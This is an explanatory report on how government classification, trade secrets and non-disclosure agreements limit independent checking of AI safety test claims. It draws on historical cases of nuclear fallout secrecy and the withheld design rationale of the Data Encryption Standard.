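# What Classification and Secrecy Cost the Scientific Scrutiny of AI Safety Claims

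## Scientific scrutiny, secrecy and AI safety claims

An AI safety claim is a statement, offered as a reason to build, release or use an AI system, that the danger from the system is below some level or that a safeguard on it works. Developers make these claims when they release a new model, and government testing bodies make them after testing the model themselves. Most of the claims are based on tests in which testers give the model a set of tasks, count how many it completes, and infer what a criminal or a hostile state could do with it. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark.

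In most of science, the next step would be to publish the tasks and results so that other people could challenge them. With AI safety tests, there are often reasons not to. The tasks may teach an attacker something, and the model is usually the company's main asset. Some tests will also be state secrets. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. These reasons may be good, but they leave outsiders with a conclusion and little to check it against.

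### What a critic needs

The claim "this model cannot complete a network attack unaided" applies only to one version of the model under one set of conditions. Someone who doubts it needs to know five things.

| What the critic needs | Why the result turns on it |
|---|---|
| The tasks | A "network attack" can mean one practice machine with a known hole, or a simulated company with dozens of machines and active defenders. |
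| The number of runs | The same model behaves differently from one run to the next, so one failure is weak evidence. |
| The scoring rule | A model that gets through nine steps out of ten scores zero under an all-or-nothing rule and 90% under a rule that counts steps. The rule also has to settle what "unaided" means, for instance whether one hint from a tester voids the run. |
| The tools allowed | A model with scanning software, a place to run code and a day to work may get much further than the same model with a text box and ten minutes. |
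| The model version | Developers keep several versions, some with safeguards that make the model refuse to attack anything. A refusal is not an inability. |

The strength of a negative test result can depend heavily on the number of runs. Suppose the testers ran the model ten times and it failed every time. If *p* is its true chance of success in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. By the usual 95% standard, then, ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. An attacker who ran such a model five times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred failures in a row would lower the upper limit on *p* to about 3%. A reader who learns only that "the model failed" cannot tell whether it failed ten times or a hundred.

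The tasks in a test are sensitive, and sometimes the tools are too. But the number of runs, the name of the model version and, for the most part, the scoring rule would probably not help an attacker. Refusing to give any details about a test therefore withholds a good deal that the usual reasons for secrecy do not cover.

### Four things that secrecy can damage

Peer review is criticism of a piece of work by experts who had no part in it. In the narrow sense, a journal editor sends a manuscript to two or three referees, and in the wide sense, anyone in the field can read the published paper and point out mistakes. Its value depends on who is allowed to criticise the work and what evidence they can see, and secrecy can limit either one without limiting the other. For example, a company can invite any critic it likes but show them only a two-page summary, while a government can show all the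 evidence but only to six people it chose.

Scientists also check each other's work through reproduction and replication. Reproduction means re-running the original analysis on the original data or code to see whether it gives the reported result. For the network attack, a critic would apply the scoring rule to the logs of the original runs and see whether the count comes out the same. Replication means repeating the study independently, with new data or runs, to see whether the finding holds. Reproduction catches miscounting and broken scoring software, but not a faulty experiment. If the testers had set up the target machine so that nobody could have broken into it, re-scoring the logs would still give a count of zero. A new test by other people, on machines they had set up themselves, would be more likely to expose the fault.

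Academics have both the time and the professional motive to check safety claims, but they need access to three things: the model, the data from the original test, and the test items. A university researcher can pay to send questions to most commercial models, but that does not give her the weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model), the version without safeguards, or a version that the company has since withdrawn. There is a scientific reason for hiding test items. Once public, they tend to end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then show only that the model has memorized the answers. To prevent this, testers use held-out tests, whose items they keep private. Secrecy can make such a test better, provided that somebody other than its owner can inspect the items. Over time, a field without access would probably also lose people, because students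 avoid topics on which they cannot publish, and fewer experts would remain who could judge the secret work.

Public trust here means relying on a finding that one cannot check oneself. A patient who takes a drug without having read the trial can reasonably trust it, largely because other people could have read the trial, including some who wanted to find faults. Secrecy prevents those people from checking and leaves the public with only the reputation of whoever makes the claim. The claim may still be true and the trust deserved, but the public has no way to find out. Prolonged secrecy can also erode trust. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on secrecy, wrote in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that withholding the still-classified records of the 9/11 Commission after more than two decades raised "serious concerns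 about transparency, accountability, and public trust". The board exists to promote disclosure and offered no measurement of trust, so this is informed opinion.

### Whom each form of secrecy stops

The president sets American classification rules by executive order. Barack Obama signed the current one, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. It appears as *Classified National Security Information* (2009) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the system. An official may mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. It must also fall into one of eight categories. Two of these, scientific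 matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, would fit a government test of an AI model fairly well.

To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance (an agency's finding, after a background check, that the person is eligible), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know". The clearance requirement excludes ordinary scientists, especially foreign ones. Need to know is a finding that the person requires the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function", so it also stops scientists who already have a clearance. A suspicion that a colleague in another programme has got a number wrong is unlikely to qualify. Agencies may waive the need-to-know requirement for historians, former presidents and former senior officials, but the order contains no such waiver for a scientist who wants to check a result.

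Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment anyone produces it, without an official having to classify it. Some people want a similar rule for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect courts to see such a scheme as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. The government would then have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

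Below classification lies controlled unclassified information, or CUI: material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires agencies to protect. Nobody needs a security clearance to see it. It stops a different person, the contractor or university scientist who has read the evidence quite lawfully and would now like to publish it. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026), agencies must tell their contractors how to mark and safeguard CUI and what the penalties for misuse are, and the rules can bind people outside government through a contract. (For federally funded fundamental research, a presidential directive of 1985 had made classification the proper means of control.)

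Companies can keep information secret through trade secret protection and non-disclosure agreements. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This protection keeps the information from independent researchers as well as rivals, and in one respect it is stricter than classification. Under the executive order, officials must set a date or event for declassification and no information may stay classified indefinitely, whereas a trade secret has no expiry date and no appeals panel. A non-disclosure agreement stops people who already have the information from sharing it, such as an employee who saw a test go wrong or an outside tester who was given access on condition that the company could approve what he published.

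Several forms of secrecy can apply to a single test, so a critic who gets past one restriction may still be blocked by another. When a government tests a company's model, the weights may be a trade secret, the tasks classified, and the written summary controlled unclassified information (CUI), and all the participants may have signed nondisclosure agreements.

### How a cleared-only review works

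Governments know that secret work needs outside criticism, and they usually seek it through a cleared-only review, in which the experts must hold security clearances and may publish only what the government approves. In the United States, the National Academies, a private body of scientists that advises the government, often hosts these reviews.

The organisers' choice of reviewers is narrow from the start, because an expert without a clearance has to get one or drop out. Agencies must establish that a person needs access before they begin the clearance process. The National Academies tell volunteers who hold clearances that automated searches of criminal, terrorism and financial databases can take place at any time, and that the sponsoring agency may suspend or revoke a clearance after an alert. If the agency is sponsoring a review of its own work, the reviewer depends on it in a way that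 no journal referee depends on an author, even if the agency never abuses its position.

The reviewers then read the material in a secure room, since nobody may take classified papers off official premises without authorisation. Their meeting notes, drafts and comments fall under the same controls. According to the National Academies' security training, these need proper markings from the moment of creation, and staff destroy unmarked documents or return them to their owner within seven business days. A reviewer who gets stuck cannot take the figures home, and can discuss them with an outside expert only if that expert also has a clearance and a need to know.

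The committee deliberates in private, and reviewers outside it then provide a second round of criticism. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, listed what the Academy had to make available about this process, including committee appointments, minutes of closed meetings and the names of external reviewers, except where freedom-of-information law allowed it to withhold them. The public may therefore learn the names of people who objected to a draft but not their objections.

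The text then goes to the government, where officials remove whatever they consider classified. An author who thinks a cut is unjustified cannot use the order's procedure for challenging classification decisions, because it does not cover documents that people must submit for review before publication.

Finally, if the full report contains exempt material, the U.S. Code requires the Academy to publish an abbreviated version without it. The amount left out varies. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is the abbreviated report of a study that Congress requested on the methods the government uses to assess nuclear risk. Its subtitle describes it as an abridgement of a CUI version, but the catalogue entry describes it as an abridgement of "the classified report", so a reader cannot easily tell how many rounds of cuts were made. An "expanded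 abbreviated" edition, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), followed a year later, which suggests that some of the material left out in 2023 was safe to publish. For a study of cybersecurity research, the National Academies instead planned a first public report based only on public information. Outsiders can check such a report against its sources, but they cannot learn anything about the secret programme from it.

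This kind of review lets experts examine the actual evidence, which is far better than nothing. But readers of the summary have to trust the reviewers, much as they previously had to trust the agency.

### The rule against hiding mistakes

Officials could use secrecy to cover their own failures, and the executive order forbids this. Under section 1.7, nobody may classify information, or keep it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency", restrain competition, or delay the release of information that needs no protection. The section also bars classifying basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently break the rules face penalties ranging from a reprimand to removal.

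Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials follow this rule, mainly because it is about purpose. A report that a safety test failed embarrasses the people who ran the test, and it may also help an enemy. An official who classifies the report can cite security sincerely or cite it to avoid embarrassment, and the marking on the document will be the same.

The people best placed to challenge a classification decision are those who already have access to the information. The order encourages these "authorized holders" to challenge the information's status. In the year that the Federation of American Scientists (2018) described, government employees brought hundreds of such challenges and won 8% of them. Their successes show that some of the markings were wrong, and that it took someone who could read the documents to notice. The 8% is not an error rate for classification as a whole, since employees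 choose what to contest and most challenges came from a few agencies.

An outsider can file a freedom-of-information request, but agencies may withhold records that are "properly classified", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1*. An agency may refuse to say whether a record exists if its existence is itself classified. It may also classify a previously undisclosed document after receiving the request, as long as a senior official takes part in the decision. An outsider can also ask for a declassification review and appeal to a panel of officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments and other agencies. The executive order on classification itself creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

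A 2011 complaint shows how hard classification rules are to enforce, even for an expert who has the document. J. William Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office, complained to the office that officials had wrongly classified a document that prosecutors used to indict Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official. The agency had declassified the document while the case was under way. In December 2012 Leonard's successor found no violation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed*, Leonard replied that the decision preserved an "unbroken record" in which no official had ever been held accountable for abusing the classification system. Asked why, the successor pointed to a culture in which protecting information gets more emphasis than policing overclassification.

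Outsiders therefore mostly see the evidence late. Under the order, material stays classified for ten years by default, officials can extend that to 25, and some material stays closed for longer. Until the papers are released, readers cannot compare what officials knew with what they told the public at the time.

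## 1946 to 1963: fallout safety under nuclear secrecy

The files of the US Atomic Energy Commission make that comparison possible for fallout, the radioactive dust that falls after a nuclear explosion. Congress created the Commission as a civilian agency in 1946, and on 1 January 1947 the Commission took over the laboratories and secrets of the wartime Manhattan Project. It developed the bombs and tested them, first in the Pacific and from 1951 in Nevada as well. It also assured people downwind that they were safe, while it held most of the measurements needed to dispute this.

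### The 1947 instruction

The Commission inherited reports on hospital patients whom Manhattan Project doctors had injected with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing the report on two patients in Chicago because he thought it revealed nothing that the secrecy rules protected. Two months later a declassification officer at the Commission decided against releasing it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton had appointed to search the files, gave the officer's reasons in *The AEC's Reaction*, part of its 1995 report. He objected that the Chicago report recorded no consent from the patients, that the public would react badly to its "coldly scientific manner", and that it could bring "a devastating lawsuit".

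On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this reasoning into a general instruction. He told officials to withhold and classify as secret any document that mentioned human experiments and might turn the public against the Commission or "result in legal suits", as quoted in the Deseret News article *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994).

Staff then had to decide what counted as an experiment. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *National Security and Governmental Prestige*, the declassification section at first included accidental exposures and routine checks on plant workers, until an Army colonel said only deliberate administration needed to be secret. Public relations and insurance officials kept reading medical research papers before release until at least April 1949. The insurance branch worried that one paper might "arouse some claim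 consciousness" among former employees.

In 1950, scientists compiled the full report on the plutonium injections. It became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the Commission kept it from the public until 1971. For two decades, workers depended on safety rules based on human evidence that no outside physiologist could check.

The instruction is evidence of motives in 1947 and should not be taken to explain every later decision. President Truman's 1951 order limited classification to national security, an early form of today's rule against classifying information to hide embarrassment. By 1955, less than 5% of the Commission's medical programme was classified, according to the chairman of its biomedical advisers, but there was more secrecy around weapons tests.

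### The Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released the energy of about 15 million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb and about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited atolls to the east and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the zone the Americans had told ships to avoid.

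The Atomic Energy Commission announced on 11 March that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had received some radiation, that there were no burns and that all were well. Within weeks, many of the islanders developed burns. After the boat reached port with 23 sick men, Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, told reporters that it must have been inside the danger zone and suggested that the chemistry of the coral had caused the sores. The boat's radio operator died that September. The Commission's *Thyroid Disease in Rongelap Islanders* (1964) recorded that doctors examining the islanders ten years after the exposure found nodules in the thyroid glands of three teenagers, and that the diagnoses after surgery included a malignant tumour.

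Without access to the Commission's data, Kenjiro Kimura's group at the University of Tokyo separated the elements in the ash and identified uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons strike ordinary uranium. This revealed one of the most closely held facts about the weapon, that it had a jacket of ordinary uranium and got much of its energy from splitting that uranium. Splitting uranium also makes most of the radioactive debris, which is why a so-called hydrogen bomb was far dirtier than the name suggested.

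In the United States, Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, used the boat's position, the crew's injuries and what officials had let slip about the explosion's size to argue that a single bomb could make an enormous area dangerous to live in. He made this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from November 1954. The Commission published its own account on 15 February 1955, more than eleven months after the test. It reported that survival across about 7,000 square miles downwind might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter.

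Outsiders could do this because fallout leaves more evidence than other kinds of secrets, and anyone with a detector can find it. An Eastman Kodak researcher had inferred an explosion from a batch of fogged film after tracing the film's materials to Iowa.

### Two ways to measure strontium-90

By then the Commission was also studying strontium-90, a slower hazard that loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. Living things handle it much like calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to cows to milk, and children build it into their bones and teeth. In the summer of 1953 the Rand Corporation, a think tank that advised the Air Force, held a conference on measuring how much had accumulated around the world. A secret programme, Project Sunshine, followed. Even the letters of invitation were to be classified or returned by registered mail.

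Rand's plan called for 72 samples worldwide, twelve from each of six places: the Utah–Idaho area, Kansas or Iowa, Boston, South America, England and Japan. Each place would supply four samples from each of three age groups, half of them bone and half teeth. Staff used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants from abroad. At a closed meeting in January 1955, Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Commission, told colleagues that anyone who could do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country. *In 1950's, U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995) made the remark widely known.

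The researchers knew that the individuals and the particular bones in their sample might not be representative. Laurence Kulp's group at Columbia University obtained some material from Houston, where the law let scientists use unclaimed bodies, mostly those of poor people. Kulp said in 1995 that his group had acted legally throughout and that Sunshine had laid the scientific basis for the treaty against atmospheric tests. Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had been less impressed in 1956, when he complained of a "complete lack of administration".

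The Commission began to declassify the work in the mid-1950s, and Kulp's group published its bone measurements in *Science* in February 1957. Using children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90 had been half of Rand's plan, and that June Libby told a scientist at the National Institutes of Health that it was a good idea.

In St. Louis, a group of scientists and residents called the Committee for Nuclear Information publicly studied children's exposure to fallout through its Baby Tooth Survey. Enamel takes up strontium while it forms, before birth and in infancy, and hardly changes afterwards. A tooth that falls out at seven therefore records what the child absorbed seven years earlier. Volunteers handed out collection forms through schools, libraries, drugstores and scout troops. According to Washington University in St. Louis, whose dental school analysed the teeth, the project catalogued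 almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and had collected nearly 300,000 by 1970.

The survey was open but not independent of government money. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, its laboratory grew out of large Public Health Service grants in 1959. The laboratory was not running until 1961, and its detector was shielded with material from the hull of a decommissioned battleship.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the survey's results suggested the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. Eric Reiss, a physician at the university, presented the survey's findings to the Senate in 1963 in support of the test ban treaty. Those findings could only have covered the earlier part of this rise, because children born in 1963 would not lose their baby teeth until about 1970.

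Teeth from volunteers in one region are not a random sample either, and strontium in a tooth measures exposure, not illness. The trend has held up, however. In *Strontium-90 in Baby Teeth as a Basis for Estimating U.S. Cancer Deaths* the researchers found the pattern in teeth consistent with those in bones and milk. (They also counted about 100,000 teeth that nobody had ever tested, so the usual total overstates the number of measurements.)

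This agreement is some evidence that secrecy had not made the bone measurements wrong. But secrecy left outsiders arguing about strontium for several years without the best data. It probably also prevented the agency from collecting many samples, because an agency with a cover story could not appeal to parents through local drugstores.

### Knapp's calculation

Both projects studied strontium. For children near the Nevada site, the larger danger in the first weeks after a test came from iodine-131. It loses half its radioactivity in eight days, and the body concentrates it in the thyroid, a gland in the neck that weighs about two grams in an infant. Harold Knapp, who worked in the Commission's Fallout Studies Branch, calculated the dose to these children's thyroids.

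Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, used measurements from three Nevada tests in the summer of 1962 to relate gamma radiation over open ground, which monitors had recorded for years, to iodine in fresh milk, which they had seldom measured. He then applied the relation to St. George, Utah, 125 miles from the site of a test code-named Harry, which took place on 19 May 1953. In the table, mR/h is milliroentgens per hour, a unit of gamma radiation in air; a picocurie (pCi) is about two radioactive decays a minute; and a rad is a unit of the radiation energy that tissue absorbs.

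| Step | Knapp's relation | St. George, 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition on grass | Each 1 mR/h of gamma radiation, 24 hours after the explosion, means about 100 pCi of iodine-131 per square centimetre | 16 mR/h at 36 hours, or about 27 at 24 hours, hence roughly 2,700 pCi |
| Cow | Iodine in the milk peaks four days after the dust lands, then halves every 4 to 5.5 days | Same assumption |
| Milk | Each 1 mR/h gives a peak of 25,000 to 100,000 pCi per litre | 675,000 to 2.7 million pCi per litre |
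| Child's thyroid | The child drinks a litre a day, and 30% of the iodine reaches a two-gram gland | 76 to 380 rads |

For the last step he used a formula:

dose in rads = 1.71 × 10⁻⁴ × *L* × *T* × *f* × *I*₀ / *M*

Here *L* is the litres of milk drunk a day, *T* the number of days the iodine in milk takes to halve, *f* the fraction reaching the thyroid and *M* the gland's mass in grams. *I*₀ is a notional starting level in the milk, about a third higher than the actual peak. For a peak of 200,000 pCi per litre and a halving time of five days, *I*₀ is about 267,000, and the dose comes to 34 rads. An adult's thyroid weighs around 20 grams, so with the same milk and uptake an adult receives about a tenth of the infant's dose.

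Readers of the paper can also find an error in it. Elsewhere in the paper, Knapp gives 3.6 to 18 rads for each mR/h, which at 27 mR/h would be 97 to 486 rads, not 76 to 380. He later put the St. George figure at 120 to 440 rads. Working separately, the Committee for Nuclear Information estimated 100 to 700 rads, and a Utah researcher estimated 68 rads by a method he considered less reliable. Their estimates differ widely, but they all concluded that the exposures had been significant.

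The Commission had missed this because its monitors mostly measured gamma radiation from outside the body, and by that measure the doses looked modest. In an example Knapp worked through, people received an average of 0.03 rad from outside, while a child drinking local milk received 1.6 to 7.4 rads to the thyroid, some 50 to 250 times as much. Monitors who did sample milk often came too late or went to the wrong farms. After one of the 1962 tests, their highest reading was 9,000 pCi per litre, but Knapp saw evidence of 200,000, and perhaps several times more, in rural areas east of Salt Lake City. The risk was greatest for families who drank milk from their own cow, and Knapp recommended making a list of these cows because nobody had one.

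Ignorance explains only part of this. In *Criteria for Establishing Short Term Permissible Ingestion of Fallout Material* (1957), Gordon Dunning, a health physicist at the Commission, had already named the thyroid dose from iodine as one of three limits on what people could safely eat and drink after a test. So the agency had the principle by April 1957, but six years later Knapp's colleagues were still arguing over what it implied for 1953.

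### Getting it published

Knapp's first report on radioiodine went to Charles Dunham, head of the Division of Biology and Medicine, in September 1962. The archive lists *Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962* as "Official use only", and Dunham (1962) replied under the same marking in *Dunham memorandum to Harold A. Knapp, October 24, 1962*. Since 1950 this had been an informal label rather than a classification, so readers needed no clearance and nobody could go to prison for passing the paper on. The label still kept papers inside the agency, much as "controlled unclassified information" can today.

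The sharpest criticism of the next version came from the officials responsible for safety at the tests. Dunning (1963) wrote 18 pages of comments in *Gordon M. Dunning memorandum to Nathan H. Woodruff, June 14, 1963*. Three days later his superior, Woodruff, endorsed all of them in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"* (1963). By the time Knapp (1963) sent his rebuttal on 27 June, he was writing on the letterhead of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that served the Pentagon. He copied the rebuttal to a five-member special review committee chaired by Wright Langham of Los Alamos, who had helped compile the secret plutonium report in 1950.

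Harsh criticism before publication is normal in science, and some of Dunning's objections may have been sound. But his division was defending its own record, and no outside expert could join the argument. Knapp's report became public in August 1963, in the record of congressional hearings on fallout, eleven months after he first sent his findings to Dunham.

Meanwhile, the public had been hearing about average doses. The Federal Radiation Council (1963), which advised the president on radiation limits, judged that fallout that year would remain "far short of figures which would cause concern". It estimated the whole-body dose from all past tests at about one-thirtieth of natural background over 30 years. Even if that estimate was accurate for the country as a whole, it did not indicate the dose to a baby's thyroid in St. George.

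### The later check

Congress ordered a national estimate of iodine-131 doses in 1982, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Questions and Answers on the NCI Fallout Report* (1997). Fifteen years later, the institute's director, Klausner, presented the completed report to a Senate subcommittee in *Estimated Exposures and Thyroid Doses Received by the American People from Iodine-131* (1997). The National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Results of Nationwide Study of Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Tests* (1997) states that exposure lasted about two months after each of 90 tests and that doses varied by age, place and diet, "particularly milk". *National Cancer Institute summary report about estimated exposures and thyroid doses* (Hundahl, 1998) gives the average cumulative dose to Americans as 1 to 4 rads.

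This confirmed Knapp's route on a national scale. It did not settle his figure for St. George, because a national average over all ages does not give the dose to infants in one town. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Executive Summary* introduces a separate assessment of whether the National Cancer Institute's analyses were sound. Like the cancer institute, the reviewers had few useful measurements to work with, and declassification could not fill the gaps where nobody had taken any.

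### How much of this was secrecy?

The Commission had a legitimate security reason to withhold fallout data. Debris reveals how a bomb works, as Kimura's detection of uranium-237 had shown, so a full analysis of fallout could have helped a rival's designers. In February 1955, the day after the Commission's account of Bravo came out, Libby gave Congress both security and political reasons for secrecy in a letter about a planned survey of radioactivity in the Pacific. He explained that the results would involve protected weapons information. The survey itself did not, and his reasons for making it secret were to avoid reviving Japanese fears about contaminated fish and to keep "unfriendly interests" from embarrassing the United States.

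The security case for secrecy looks weaker for human tissue sampling. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found clearer documentation of public relations as a reason for the secrecy than of national security, and in 1995 surviving participants had trouble reconstructing a security reason. The committee also found that some officials had pressed for openness. In July 1947 a declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that two of its division directors thought releasing the plutonium papers would not harm the nation. In 1955 the Commission's biomedical advisers wanted all research on treating radiation injury to be unclassified unless it bore directly on weapons.

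Some of the errors would probably have happened without secrecy. Bravo's designers misjudged how one form of lithium would react, and cleared physicists with full access did not catch the mistake. In 1953 few people were worrying about iodine in milk. The risk became hard to overlook in October 1957, when a reactor fire at Windscale in England led the authorities to pour away milk from the surrounding farms. From then on, anyone with the old Nevada ground readings could have made a rough version of Knapp's estimate. Restricted data and papers must account for part of the delay until 1963, but neglect may also account for some of it, because the outsiders who finally made such estimates used mostly published figures.

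Secrecy did more damage to the correction of errors. University scientists such as Robert Pendleton in Utah were independently measuring radioactivity in milk, and Knapp wrote that their results would be more useful if the Commission gave them notice of tests and let them calibrate their instruments beforehand. He also complained that monitoring reports often omitted where and how readings were taken. In one report, the radioactivity of the parts added up to more than that of the whole, the kind of error outsiders tend to find when they try to use the data.

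There was also a conflict of interest, which openness would have exposed but not removed. William Neuman directed an atomic research project at the University of Rochester and had spoken for the Commission's experts in 1959. In 1973 he wrote that the Commission's biologists had ended up "providing a biological justification for some other agency's political decision".

### Disclosure and trust

Officials often withheld information because they expected it to cause alarm. In 1965 the Public Health Service was preparing to examine schoolchildren in southern Utah. In *PHS Studies in Utah*, Dunning (1965) reported that he and Dunham had thought trying to stop the work might do the Commission "more harm than good". He believed the statistics behind the work were faulty, which may have been true, and hoped a formal statement of the fallacies would avert "a potential fallout scare".

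The public became alarmed anyway, and the secrecy made the alarm worse. When the files were opened, they confirmed much of what people downwind had suspected. Witnesses told the Advisory Committee that the government had kept its secrets from the American public, not from the enemy. In late 1993 Congress's auditor reported thirteen secret releases of radiation into the environment, and a later search by the departments of Defense and Energy found far more. People who had seen the count rise had little reason to believe the new one was final.

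Nobody measured trust before and after, and people who testify at such hearings are likely to be the angriest. The damage was still clear to the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work. *Responsible Openness*, a report by its own Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, concluded that decades of secrecy had created suspicion and that continuing lapses in providing complete and timely information were reinforcing it.

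## 1973 to 1985: the Data Encryption Standard and the fight over publishing cryptography

In the 1970s, the US government published a cipher in full, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but withheld the reasons for its design. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and secures the government's own, had asked for those reasons to be kept secret. Cryptographers therefore had nearly the reverse of the problem in the fallout disputes, where outsiders lacked measurements. DES was meant to protect federal data that was private but not classified, and banks soon wanted to use it too.

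The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked for proposals for an encryption standard in 1973 and again in 1974. IBM, which had been working on encryption for cash machines, submitted the winning algorithm. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the Bureau published the specification in March 1975, invited comments and held two public workshops in 1976. It adopted the standard in 1977.

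### The cipher and its missing explanation

DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks using a 56-bit key, a string of 56 zeros and ones that the sender and receiver share. It splits each block into two halves and then repeats the same operation sixteen times. In each round, it expands one half from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some of the bits, then combines these with 48 bits of the key using exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It feeds the result through eight substitution tables, known as S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. It then shuffles the output, combines it with the other half of the block, again using exclusive-or, and swaps the halves.

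The tables matter most because they are the only nonlinear part of the cipher. Coppersmith (1994) explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that a cipher with linear tables would be trivial to break. Anyone could read the 64 entries in each table, but IBM would not say how it had chosen them.

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records how 42 experts from government, industry and universities reacted to this in September 1976. Walter Tuchman of IBM told them that his team had applied for export approval and discovered that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". The NSA had asked IBM not to divulge these principles or release details of any attack the company had tried on the cipher, so the test results were secret too. Tuchman later recalled, in an interview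 quoted in Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*, that his team numbered its documents and locked them in safes.

The workshop's chairman, Julian Bigelow, thought the design principles were irrelevant because the algorithm was fully specified. People could indeed build, use and attack it without knowing the principles. John Scantlin, whose company wanted to use DES to protect large money transfers, replied that he knew how it worked "but not why it works". The workshop report conceded that independent checking would be easier if IBM published its design criteria.

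Critics suspected that the key was short enough for the NSA to find by trying every possibility. They also suspected that the tables hid a trapdoor, a concealed regularity that would let anyone who knew of it recover keys with little computation.

### The length of the key

A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. According to Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a paper design in 1977 for a $20 million machine that would recover one key a day. To try every key in a day, a machine with a million chips would need to test about 830,000 keys a second on each chip. At the workshop, Tuchman said he thought such a machine would cost ten times Hellman's figure and that nobody would build it. An earlier workshop had produced an estimate of at least $72 million, with completion in 1990.

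Each extra bit doubles the work, so small changes in length have large effects.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all, on a machine that tries every 56-bit key in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | Under 6 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 1 day |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 256 days |

The participants concluded that 48 bits would be too short for most purposes and that 56 was adequate for business at the time. They did not know that the NSA had wanted 48. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who drew on an internal agency history declassified decades later, the agency tried to talk IBM down from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. (The history is Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*.)

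The public learned of this in stages. In April 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gave a classified staff study's conclusions in four pages. It said that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but that the agency had not tampered with the design and IBM had made the decisions. It did not mention 48 bits. In a speech the following year, Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the charge of tampering with the standard to weaken it "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs judges his statements "misleading, if not incorrect". One could argue in his defense that Inman meant the algorithm and not the key, but few listeners would have known to make that distinction.

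Inman has since said the aim was encryption that would protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. Richard George, who helped evaluate DES for the agency, said instead in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the goal was to make the algorithm as strong as possible. He added that the evaluators had not expected it to stay in use for so long. His account fits the design of the tables much better than it fits the length of the key.

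Engineers settled the matter by designing and building the hardware. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In the summer of 1998, a $250,000 computer found one in 56 hours. According to the *DES Key Search Project* page, it was built by Cryptography Research, Advanced Wireless Technologies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The builders complained that US officials were still giving far higher estimates of the cost. In January 1999, the machine and 100,000 networked computers together found a key in 22 hours.

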